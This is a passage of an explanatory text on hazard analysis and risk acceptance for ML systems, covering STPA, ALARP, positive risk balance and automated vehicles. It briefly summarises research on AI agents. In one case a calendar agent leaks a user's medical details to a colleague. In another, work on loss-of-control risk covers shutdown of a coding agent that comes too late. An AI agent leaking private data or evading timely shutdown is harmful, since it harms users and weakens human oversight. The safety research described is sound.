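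A production manager might be at the top of the control structure, setting the belt speed and approving new versions of the neural network. The operator, who is below the manager, teaches the arm and clears up fallen objects. The controller commands the arm to move or stop, and gets feedback from the camera and its network. The manager gets feedback from output figures and accident reports.

Analysts then take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the controller's stop command, they might write:

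| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not order a stop while a hand is within the protective distance |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The controller orders a stop while the arm is pressing a hand against the belt, so the hand stays trapped |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller orders a stop after the hand has already come too close |
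| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller lets the arm restart while the hand is still near it |

An analyst who considered only whether the stop works could easily miss the trapped hand, because in that case the stop works perfectly.

### From one unsafe action to three requirements

Suppose the analysts take the case where the controller doesn't order a stop, and look for causes.

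The network may have missed the hand. The protective distance for a fast arm was 1.3 metres, assuming that the hand is detected at once. If the camera takes ten images per second and the network may miss a hand in at most two images in a row, up to 0.3 seconds can pass before the first detection. If the hand and the arm approach each other at 2 metres per second each, the gap between them shrinks by another 1.2 metres in that time. The ML component must therefore detect any hand within 2.5 metres of the arm in at least one of every three successive images, in every type of glove that the factory issues. This requirement limits how long the network may keep missing a hand, unlike the 95% of frames in Hawkins's stop-sign example.

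The operator's hand may also be out of the camera's view. Suppose objects sometimes fall behind the arm, and the operator reaches past the arm to get them because a supervisor counts dropped objects. An instruction not to reach wouldn't remove the reason for reaching. A better requirement on the operator's task is that fallen objects slide into a tray beyond the arm's reach, and that the operator empties the tray only when the arm is off.

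The controller may also detect the hand but not order a stop because its protective distance is out of date. This can happen if the manager raises the belt speed to finish an order, the arm speeds up to match, and nobody tells the engineer who set the distance. The organisation therefore needs a rule that nobody raises the belt speed until a named engineer has recalculated the distance and repeated the tests. In case people ignore this rule, the engineer can also set the controller to stop the line if the belt exceeds the approved speed.

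A better network would help only with the missed hand. A team that measures only detection rates could spend a year improving them without addressing the other two causes, which is a strong practical reason to analyse the whole system.

No network will meet the one-in-three requirement every time, and STPA doesn't provide a tolerable failure rate. It is a worst-case method, so analysts assume that an unsafe control action will lead to its hazard. "Never" is a reasonable requirement for a rule about belt speed, but for a learned component the team has to either set a tolerable failure rate by some other means or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the network, such as a light curtain.

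The lack of probabilities also makes it hard to set priorities. If five controllers each have four control actions, and each action can be unsafe in four ways, there are 80 combinations to examine, and each unsafe action can have several causes. A team can rank the results by the severity of the loss, but that doesn't help when most of them lead to the same injury. Teams using REAL have the same difficulty prioritising obstacles.

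Working through all 80 combinations does not make the analysis complete either. If nobody included the cleaner who wipes the belt at night, none of the combinations involves the cleaner. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that nobody can verify before deployment that a safety analysis has found every way a system could cause harm, and that experienced engineers legitimately disagree about how to analyse the same system. This applies to every method of hazard analysis, but STPA at least leaves a diagram in which a colleague can notice that the cleaner is missing.

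### Experience with machine learning

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, STPA addresses both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies, which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 treat separately. This makes it attractive to carmakers. In 2022, Acar Celik, Cârlan and colleagues applied STPA to an ML-based perception component in a car to work out its safety requirements. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) cites their work along with an STPA-based study of lane-keeping assistance.

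After deriving requirements, engineers also have to state them precisely enough to test. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 126 studies and found that specifying requirements was one of the most common challenges.

Developers outside traditional safety engineering have shown interest in STPA but doubt that they could use it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews at six companies with 30 people whose work involved the social and ethical risks of ML. The researchers explained STPA for about five minutes, using a new surgical technique as the example, and then discussed it with the participants for ten. They did the same for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty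 of detection, and multiply the three scores.

Participants liked the structure of both methods, and they liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose. One research scientist's reason for avoiding FMEA's scores was that for some future risks "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

Their main doubts were about the organisation. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies would need to hire a new type of person. Participants expected STPA to require more training than FMEA, and wanted concrete evidence that it worked before investing in it. Another research scientist said it was very hard to get people to write down a model of an entire ML system, which is STPA's second step. These were first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, so they are better evidence of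 the obstacles to adoption than of the method's value.

The group then tried both methods on software that generates images from text. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had built or evaluated text-to-image models. The researchers analysed three parts of the work: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and the artists' use of the product. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions for data preparation and 16 for the product. These counts come from lists that the researchers describe as incomplete.

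Both FMEA and STPA revealed that a filter meant to remove languages other than English might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethical and legal guidelines might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. An FMEA of the filters would probably miss this because it concerns the timing of communication between two teams.

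This comparison is suggestive at best. The same person led both analyses of each part, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they didn't check whether the hazards they found occur in practice. The hours are useful as a minimum, because they cover one analyst and an incomplete list. A team that had to agree on a full control structure for a car would need far longer.

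### RL-STPA and the delivery drone

STPA is harder to apply when a single network turns sensor readings directly into movements, because the network contains no separate controllers to draw. Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) may produce such a network.

RL-STPA, published in April 2026, replaces the control structure with the phases of a mission. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package in a forest, then split the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They defined unsafe actions for each phase, such as avoiding a tree too late or too weakly. Since they couldn't find the causes by reading the network, they changed the conditions and recorded what happened. For obstacle avoidance, they flew 20 simulated flights at each wind speed:

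| Wind (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The drone's success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed the failures mostly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too strong or too weak. They concluded that the drone was safe to use in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 metres per second.

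That conclusion is too favourable. At 4.5 metres per second, one of 20 flights failed, and a sample this small is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 25%. In calm air, the drone also came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres on flights that the study counted as successes. The study lists violating this distance as a hazard, so under STPA the drone had already entered a state that it must never be in.

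The phases also leave out much of what makes STPA useful. The analysis considers only unsafe actions by the drone and includes no dispatcher who decides whether to fly, even though the wind limit only works if a person or a sensor enforces it. The study also doesn't compare the hazard analysis with an ordinary robustness test, which would probably have included wind too, so it is unclear how much the hazard analysis added.

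RL-STPA connects hazards to training. Senczyszyn and colleagues added practice in gradually stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they left the results for later work. The method also aims to estimate how likely each loss scenario is, which brings it closer to risk-driven assurance than to Leveson's original approach. Estimating likelihood seems hard to avoid for a learned controller, because a list of possible collisions is not much use without knowing which of them happen.

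### Agents that choose their own tools

A language-model agent chooses which tools to use, such as email or a database. Each tool call may be harmless on its own while the sequence does damage. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, January 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. It can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and tells the colleague that the treatment is the reason.

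Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to prevent this. They list the people affected, including others at the meeting, and what each values. A leak of private information is a loss because the user values privacy, and a late update is a loss because the colleague values timely notice. From these losses they derive two requirements. Emails must leave out private information unless the user has authorised sharing it, and the agent must promptly notify everyone at an event of any change to it.

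A language model might ignore such requirements, so the researchers turn them into rules that separate software can enforce. One rule is that event details must be kept from people who aren't attending, and that anything derived from those details is at least as private. Another is that every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each attendee. Before each tool call, the software would block the call, allow it, require another call to follow it, or ask the user. The software needs labels on the data to apply the rules, so the researchers propose making these labels compulsory in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

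They checked the idea in Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for cases that break a rule. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none up to a fixed length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and send emails. The check covers only a simplified model, and a real tool that labelled a medical appointment "public" would defeat the rules. But the approach has an advantage over asking a second language model to look for leaks, because the rule works even if no model recognises that an appointment's title is sensitive.

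Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a specific task, because the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes precise safety requirements difficult to state. The practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed in 2022 had the same worry about models with no defined application. The analysis also grows with the number of tools, from nine ordered pairs of calls for three tools to 2,500 for 50. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is even harder to analyse. It may have only one tool, "run this code", but the context can be almost anything, so the list of unsafe actions contains little more than "runs harmful code".

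Analysts can still study the controls around such an agent, because the people in charge of it have a short list of actions, such as approving its work or shutting it down. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) does this for a coding agent inside a generic AI company. One of the unsafe control actions it lists is a shutdown command that comes too late, because either the company's procedure is slow or the warning arrived late. This leads to practical requirements, such as a time limit on responding to warnings.

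Other requirements are much vaguer. One from Carlucci and colleagues is that safeguards must match or exceed the agent's actual capabilities at all times, which nobody can test without a good measure of those capabilities. They worked from public documents and acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have found different hazards. They chose not to rank the hazards because they had no data on how often anything goes wrong.

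STPA therefore seems to work for agents when either the agent's task or the set of controls around it is narrow. It does not provide a way to list in advance what a general-purpose agent might do.

### Language models as the analysts

STPA takes a lot of work, so it is tempting to give the task to a language model. The method is well suited to this because its fixed phrases ("not provided", "stopped too soon") turn easily into questions for a model. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), by Diemert and Weber, describes an early test in which two analysts judged the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios that a model identified for a water heater. They found useful information in 64% of the responses.

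*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's analyses of an automatic emergency brake and an electricity management system with analyses that human experts had already published. ChatGPT alone was too unreliable, but experts who went back and forth with it could do better than experts alone. Prompts written specifically for STPA made ChatGPT's answers more relevant but tended to make them less comprehensive.

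Later results vary. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built a free tool and report high accuracy on STPA models made by engineers and researchers. But Siddique cites a study in which about half of the unsafe control actions from ChatGPT-4 needed expert correction. Current models are far better than those of 2023, so the share of errors has probably fallen. Even with better models, though, comparison with a human analysis can't reveal hazards that both the person and the model missed.

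Siddique is more concerned about how the model affects the engineer. Suppose a model analyses a care robot and lists collisions and mechanical failures. An engineer who starts from this list will probably check its entries and may never consider how a person with dementia would respond to a warning light. Siddique suggests that engineers do their own analysis first and then ask the model for gaps, or that people and model work separately and merge their results. The advice takes little effort to follow and agrees with general research on how first impressions anchor judgement. But the formulas behind it are theoretical, and the estimate that engineers would spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking the model's output is Siddique's own.

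In July 2026, Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to the analysis tool itself. Such a tool can invent a safety standard, write a requirement too vague to test, or leave no record of which model produced a result. They used hazards like these to derive eight principles for running the tool, such as logging every model call, and combined those principles with 21 for the analysis, such as not inventing standards.

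Their tool also prevents the model from skipping any combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. Ordinary code creates an empty slot for each combination, and the model must fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. However, the model also proposes the control structure, so it can still leave out a controller.

Coverage of the principles varied widely between models. When the tool analysed its own design, two stronger models (Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4) together covered 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight of the others. Two weaker models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. Tetteh and colleagues treat this as evidence that a capable model can rediscover the principles from the tool's design, but the prompt contained all 29 principles, so the stronger models may partly have been repeating the prompt.

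The measure of coverage is also rough, because it searches for keywords, and longer texts contain more of them. When the researchers described the same tool in 66, 227 and 490 words, the weaker pair covered four, three and eight of the eight principles respectively. In an earlier run, coverage seemed to jump when the prompt contained the full set of principles, but the researchers report that this result disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

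A separate test gives better evidence that the principles help. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as analysis with invented citations. Adding the 21 analysis principles to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

Under identical settings, a single model found between 48 and 248 unsafe control actions in the tool's design. No practising safety engineers scored these analyses, so it is unclear whether the longest list is more thorough than the shortest.

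## Whether benefits may be weighed against risks

Once engineers know how the sorting robot could injure someone, the factory has to decide whether the robot is worth having. It should do so before anyone trains a network, because changing to another design is cheapest then. The table uses invented figures to compare four ways of sorting.

| Design | Objects sorted per hour | Injuries per million hours |
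|---|---|---|
| Camera and neural network, with the operator beside the arm | 900 | 3 |
| Light curtain that stops the arm whenever anyone reaches in | 750 | 1 |
| Arm behind a fence, which engineers reprogram for each new product | 700 | 0.2 |
| Sorting by hand | 500 | 4 |

Sorting by hand also carries a risk, since people strain their wrists. A team that compares the network only with hand sorting will find the network both faster and safer. Compared with the light curtain, though, the network sorts 150 more objects an hour, with two more injuries per million hours, and this is the trade the factory would be making. The light curtain is also rule-based, so nobody has to define what a hand is.

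The benefits are uncertain too. If false alarms are common, the network may sort only 700 objects an hour instead of 900. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected output is 800, and the gain over the light curtain falls from 150 to 50. A risk model such as Camilli and colleagues' can support this decision only if its positive events include gains in output as well as avoided collisions.

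Under NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a team first decides whether to proceed with a system early in the process. The framework groups the work into four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (context, benefits and possible harms), Measure and Manage. Under Map, the team documents the expected benefits, the damage errors could do, and the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad. According to the framework, the team should then know enough for "an initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The team reconsiders the decision under Manage, when it has measurements.

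NIST also tells teams to consider viable non-AI alternatives, but its framework lists this under Manage. A team that worked strictly in order could train and test a hand detector before looking at a light curtain. Comparing alternatives under Map makes more sense, and NIST does expect Map to inform the decision on whether the problem needs AI. In *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, the British workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counts the choice of concept as part of design and wants designers to consider health and safety from that point on.

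NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. It notes that analysis can reveal a trade-off, but that resolving it depends on the values involved. In December 2026, NIST released a draft successor to the framework for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence") (NIST, 2026).

### Four acceptance criteria

*As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) is the main British criterion. HSE's *ALARP* explains it as weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The weighing deliberately favours safety. In a judgment HSE quotes, an owner may leave out a measure only after showing a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. Suppose a light curtain would cost a factory €10,000 over its life and prevent injuries an economist would value at €4,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP,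 to leave it out, the factory would have to argue that paying two and a half times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and it might well lose.

The benefit in this calculation comes from the safety measure, such as lives saved and lower costs for the emergency services, as HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* sets out. It does not include the number of objects the robot sorts, although a factory could argue that a slower line is part of the sacrifice. ALARP therefore permits a risk that would be far too expensive to reduce, but only up to a limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, for sites where major accidents are possible, describes three regions of risk, one of which is unacceptable.

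*Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB, "overall at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. "Overall" allows trade-offs, so a new train could be slightly less safe in fires if it were much safer in derailments. GAMAB is hard to apply to an ML component that does something no earlier machine could do.

*Minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM) permits a system to add only a small amount to the risk of death that people already face. In the usual railway version, the baseline is the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children and young teenagers, which is about 2 in 10,000 a year. One technical system may add at most 1 in 100,000 a year.

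A *positive risk balance* compares the new system with the people it replaces. The term comes from the 2017 report of a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving. It permits a system that still hurts people, as long as it hurts fewer than human drivers do. According to the University of York, the system may be slightly worse than a person in some situations if the overall balance is positive. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports growing attention to this criterion for automated driving.

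The criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. Suppose a driverless truck proposed for a factory uses ML to avoid people, and a worker who shares the floor with it has a 2 in 100,000 chance of being killed by it each year. The chance is 6 in 100,000 for trucks with human drivers and 0.4 in 100,000 for older driverless trucks without ML.

| Criterion | Comparison | Result for the new truck |
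|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Human drivers, 6 in 100,000 | Passes |
| GAMAB | Older driverless trucks, 0.4 in 100,000 | Fails, unless the older trucks do too different a job to be comparable |
| MEM | Fixed limit, 1 in 100,000 | Fails |
| ALARP | Cost of the next safety measure | Fails until every remaining measure is grossly disproportionate |

A company should commit to a criterion before measuring the risk, because afterwards it can usually find one that its product meets.

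### Arguing a fixed limit and ALARP separately

In 2021, Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, proposed that an assurance case for an ML component argue two claims separately. The first is that the failure rate is below a fixed limit, with a stated level of statistical confidence, and the second is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They include the limit because a team can do its best and still produce something dangerous, and ALARP because ML changes so quickly that any fixed list of safety measures soon goes out of date.

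Their example is a driverless truck in a factory. Older driverless trucks do not rely on ML for safety, but they can interpret little of their surroundings, which restricts their use. A human forklift driver looks for eye contact or a hand signal to judge whether somebody is giving way. To work as flexibly, the driverless truck needs a learned component that recognises such signals. The dangerous error is to detect a signal that nobody gave, and the limit allows this in at most one of *N* cases.

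Kläs and colleagues draw a curve of the failure rate against the effort spent on safety. It falls steeply at first and then flattens. As an invented example, suppose the first version detects a false signal in 1% of cases, and each further €100,000 halves that rate. Suppose also that a step counts as reasonably practicable if it lowers the rate by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Total spent | False signals | Removed by the last €100,000 |
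|---|---|---|
| €0 | 1% | |
| €100,000 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| €200,000 | 0.25% | 0.25 points |
| €300,000 | 0.125% | 0.125 points |
| €400,000 | 0.063% | 0.063 points |
| €500,000 | 0.031% | 0.031 points |
| €600,000 | 0.016% | 0.016 points |

ALARP alone requires the company to spend €300,000. If the limit is one false signal in 300 cases, the truck meets it after €200,000, but ALARP still requires the company to spend €100,000 more. If the limit is one in 5,000, the company has to spend €600,000 to meet it. After €300,000, the truck is already as safe as reasonably practicable, but it detects a false signal once in 800 cases, about six times that limit.

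In a less artificial case, Kläs and colleagues note that a state-of-the-art traffic sign recogniser might get one stop sign in 200 wrong. That may be the best anyone can reasonably do, but a car that relied on the recogniser would regularly ignore other people's right of way. If a company can't afford to reach the limit, it should not use the component for that job and has to go back to the alternatives it considered at the start.

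The limit is also harder to meet than the table suggests. A truck whose true failure rate is just below one in 5,000 will often fail a test that requires high confidence, so the team needs a margin below the limit.

Separating the claims makes it clearer what each piece of evidence supports. Careful training and analysis of draft models support the ALARP claim. Only tests on fresh, representative data can show that the component meets the limit, so a team can't present a long list of good practices as proof that it does.

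The proposal is weaker on when to stop looking for improvements. Kläs and colleagues suggest that a team keep searching for better training settings as long as the model improves reasonably. But when one technique stops producing gains, another, such as adding a second sensor, may still bring large ones. They also leave open how to derive *N*, although they assume in the example that it comes from a positive risk balance. SMIRK's accuracy requirement had the same gap.

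### The case for a positive risk balance

If regulators keep an automated car off the road, people will drive instead, and some will cause fatal crashes. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year on certain roads and an automated system would kill 900. Waiting five years for a better system would result in 500 more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in 2017 against waiting for nearly perfect vehicles, and their work popularised the idea of deploying automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024) dispute this position in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*.

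The argument is strong if early deployment does not delay the better system. Suppose the better system would kill 500 people a year, but public anger over early crashes delays it by two years, and people drive themselves in the meantime. The delay then causes 1,000 more deaths, twice the number that early deployment prevented. Early deployment could also bring the better system sooner, because developers may learn from experience on the road.

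Some people would accept more deaths now in return for faster learning. A positive risk balance rules this out, which is one of its advantages. It also tends to set limits that machine learning can meet, whereas minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) may require failure rates too low for it to achieve.

The German commission did not consider a good average sufficient. Its second rule, as quoted in Open Road Law Blog's *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough* (2019), gives the protection of individuals precedence over "all other utilitarian considerations". The rule also makes a positive balance a condition for licensing, though not necessarily the only one.

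### Safer than what?

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, call a positive risk balance "necessary but insufficient". They object partly because the comparison with human drivers is easy to get wrong. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest. A car that drives only on the safest roads could therefore look much safer than a statewide average without being any safer than a human driver on the same roads.

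In such a comparison, the computer can also get credit for the benefits of other equipment. Suppose ordinary cars, many of them old, cause 2.0 injuries per million hours. A new car with automatic emergency braking causes 1.2 when the computer drives and 1.0 when a person drives. The computer appears to reduce injuries by 40%, but it raises the new car's injury rate by 20%. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early adopters of one driving feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off, after adjustment for other factors. Comparing the computer only with ordinary cars is the same mistake as comparing the sorting robot only with hand sorting.

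Even a fair average leaves out how the injuries happen. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of cars that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. They argue that the law would not excuse a human driver for this, since someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". US regulators also tend to act on particular dangerous behaviours. In 2022, Tesla recalled cars that did not stop completely at stop signs, and the recall did not depend on the cars' overall crash rate.

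Shared faults are another reason not to rely on an average. Thousands of cars may run the same software, so one faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause many crashes on the same day. This could happen without warning after several years of good figures. Some industries set stricter limits for accidents with many victims, and it seems reasonable to do the same for a fleet.

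### When the total falls but pedestrians are worse off

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates a vehicle's risk by combining three quantities for every scenario in its operational design domain. In simplified form:

*R* = Σ (exposure to the scenario × probability of a crash × severity of the crash)

This sum does not distinguish between the people who get hurt. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an automated car changes the number of injuries per million hours as follows, and that the comparison with human drivers is fair:

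| People injured | Human drivers | Automated car | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Everyone else, mostly people in cars | 1.5 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

The total falls by 40%, so the car has a positive risk balance. But the risk to pedestrians rises by 80%, and their share of the injuries goes from a quarter to three quarters. This result would conflict with a 2020 report for the European Commission on the ethics of automated vehicles. As Koopman and Widen describe it, the report recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk of harm than before, even if the total falls. It also suggests that automated vehicles should reduce existing inequalities, in which case keeping pedestrians at 0.5 might not be enough.

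If *R*ᵍ is the risk to group *g*, a positive risk balance requires the sum of all *R*ᵍ to fall, while the European rule requires that no single *R*ᵍ rise. The sum can also give some groups more weight. In this example, the car still lowers the weighted sum unless an injury to a pedestrian counts at least three times as much as one to somebody else (1.2 ÷ 0.4).

*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which helps explain how such a shift could happen and what to do about it. Pedestrians are more vulnerable than passengers because they have no bodywork to protect them, so a detection error that dents the car can also break a pedestrian's leg. Engineers could reduce the hazard with a better pedestrian detector, the exposure by keeping the car on motorways, or the vulnerability by fitting a softer bonnet. If any of these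 measures is affordable, ALARP would probably require it, and the conflict between pedestrians and passengers might disappear.

Protecting every group has a practical limit, because the list of groups has no natural end. Koopman and Widen mention road workers, children, people with impaired mobility and people with darker skin, among others. If a regulator checks 50 small groups, the figures for a few will probably rise by chance, and a strict rule would then block almost any vehicle. But checking too few groups hides real problems. Testing pedestrians as a single group, for example, would have hidden how often SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected the road worker. It seems best to choose the groups in advance, based on who is vulnerable and who is rare in the training data.

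If no remedy works and the car is refused, people will go on driving, and there will be 0.8 more injuries per million hours than if the car were allowed. Koopman and Widen accept that limits on shifting risk may reduce the technology's safety benefit, but they expect the public to insist on such limits anyway.

### Why medicine can weigh benefits openly

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) says that ISO 26262 and ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, suit cases where safety must be balanced against cost or performance. Of the two, ISO 14971 is much more explicit about benefits. The manufacturer first reduces the risks. If a residual risk still exceeds the acceptance criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may use data and published studies to show that the benefits of the intended use outweigh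 it. If the manufacturer cannot show this, it has to change the device or its intended use, or the risk remains unacceptable. Only benefits to health or care count, not the company's profits.

Zanotti and colleagues mention skin cancer detection software, which may be more accurate than a doctor but still makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a melanoma. Doctors miss 20 and the software misses 10, but the software also sends 300 more healthy people for a biopsy than doctors do. Most people would probably accept 300 small scars in return for ten earlier diagnoses. The scars and the earlier diagnoses go to different people, but before the scan every patient had a chance of either outcome and could have refused it.

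A pedestrian has no such choice. Someone who commutes in an automated car and rarely walks might gain from the hypothetical change, while a child who walks to school and never rides in one can only lose. The medical approach therefore applies best where the people who benefit also bear the risk.

On this view, the sorting robot's two benefits differ in who receives them. The robot spares the operator wrist strain, which can reasonably offset some of the risk to the same operator's hands. The extra output goes to the factory. An engineer who records opportunities in a risk model should therefore also record who receives each one. US practice on vehicle safety is less strict about this because, according to Koopman and Widen, a product's usefulness is one factor in deciding whether its risk is unreasonable.

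### Whether rights can enter the sum

If harm includes loss of rights, a risk model has to cover more than injuries. The robot's camera films the operator's hands all day, and a manager could use the images to track how fast each person works. Engineers can estimate how many people the camera films, how long the company keeps the images and how likely somebody is to misuse them. Article 9 of the EU AI Act and the draft standard prEN 18228 similarly bring fundamental rights into risk management.

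The model can include a right without allowing a benefit to offset its loss. If 150 more objects an hour could justify constant surveillance, the right to privacy would not protect the operator whenever violating it was profitable. The alternative is to treat the right as a limit that every design must respect before anyone compares benefits. The EU's ban on AI for social scoring works this way. Zanotti and colleagues explain that the AI Act prohibits such systems but allows high-risk systems that meet strict requirements.

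The German commission took a similar approach to unavoidable crashes. It rejected offsetting one person's life against another's, and held that a car must not sacrifice people who have no part in the automated journey, such as a bystander on the pavement. But it conceded that reducing the number of innocent people harmed might sometimes be justifiable. Koopman and Widen suggest a simple version for software, in which the car may try to reduce the harm once a crash is likely, but may not steer towards anyone who was not already in danger. For example, it could not swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers.

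This rule works for a deliberate manoeuvre but is difficult to extend to ordinary risk. Every car puts pedestrians at some risk, so an absolute right not to be endangered would prohibit driving. Some industries deal with this by setting a maximum yearly risk for any individual, regardless of cost, and weighing costs and benefits only below it. This resembles Kläs and colleagues' combination of a limit and ALARP, except that the limit protects each person separately. Setting such an individual limit seems the most workable way to account for rights in engineering decisions.

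### Which disagreements data could settle

Much of the dispute over the hypothetical car depends on facts that a company could collect. It would have to count injuries separately for each group of road users, and collect the same counts for the same model of car driven by people on comparable roads and in comparable weather. The counts should include crashes for which the police blame someone else, since an automated car that brakes unpredictably may often get hit from behind without being at fault. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends looking at major and minor injuries as well as deaths. Injuries are more common than deaths, so the company would have enough data to draw conclusions sooner.

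Some results would end the argument. If the same car caused fewer injuries in every group when a person drove it, there would be no safety case for letting the computer drive. If a lower speed in towns brought pedestrian injuries back to 0.5 and added two minutes to a journey, people on both sides could probably accept the car.

If pedestrian injuries stay at 0.9 whatever the engineers try, someone has to decide whether preventing three injuries to other people justifies causing one to a pedestrian, and more data will not settle that. It helps to ask anyone who says no whether they would still refuse if the ratio were 30 to one. Someone who would then accept is giving pedestrians extra weight, and the size of that weight is negotiable, whereas someone who would refuse at any ratio is asserting that pedestrians have a right not to be injured for other people's benefit.

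In a survey that Koopman and Widen cite, people considered automated cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, and broadly acceptable only if they were about a hundred times as safe. This standard is far stricter than a positive risk balance, but the survey does not prove that it is correct, since people would also die while waiting for cars to meet it. The developer is poorly placed to make this choice alone, because it earns money from the car and its engineers are no more exposed to the risks than anyone else. NIST suggests that the people and communities a system may affect should help to set the boundaries for its operation. For automated cars, they would have to include people who encounter the cars only as pedestrians.

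## Whether estimated risk can carry an assurance argument

A team has to know a system's risk to apply any acceptance criterion. Conventional safety engineering and risk-driven assurance both start from an estimate of that risk but use the estimate differently.

| | Conventional safety engineering | Risk-driven assurance |
|---|---|---|
| What sets requirements | Hazard analysis, with an integrity level that fixes how rigorously the team must work | A risk model, with a target that the estimated risk must reach |
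| What counts as evidence | Records of the prescribed methods, and tests against each requirement | Any result that changes an estimated likelihood or severity |
| What a failed test means | A defect to correct | A defect to correct, and a reason to raise the estimate and test similar conditions |
| When work stops | When the system meets its requirements and an assessor accepts the argument | When the estimated risk, including its uncertainty, is below the limit |
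| What happens after release | The team corrects reported problems and reassesses its own changes | Field data keep changing the estimate, which can reopen the argument |

Conventional practice also starts from a judgement of risk, but mostly fixes it early as an integrity level. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how this level also determines how independent the people who check the work must be. If the tests go badly, the team corrects the software but usually keeps the same level. Risk-driven assurance instead treats the judgement as a quantity that each test can change. The difference is smaller than it used to be, because ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 also feed problems from the field back into the requirements.

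A fixed level has the advantage that an engineer can be wrong about the risk by a factor of three and still choose the right level. A risk estimate that the team revises after every test is useful only if tests can determine the risk.

### How many tests a failure rate requires

Suppose each trial fails with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean record very unlikely, say less than 5%. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

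(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

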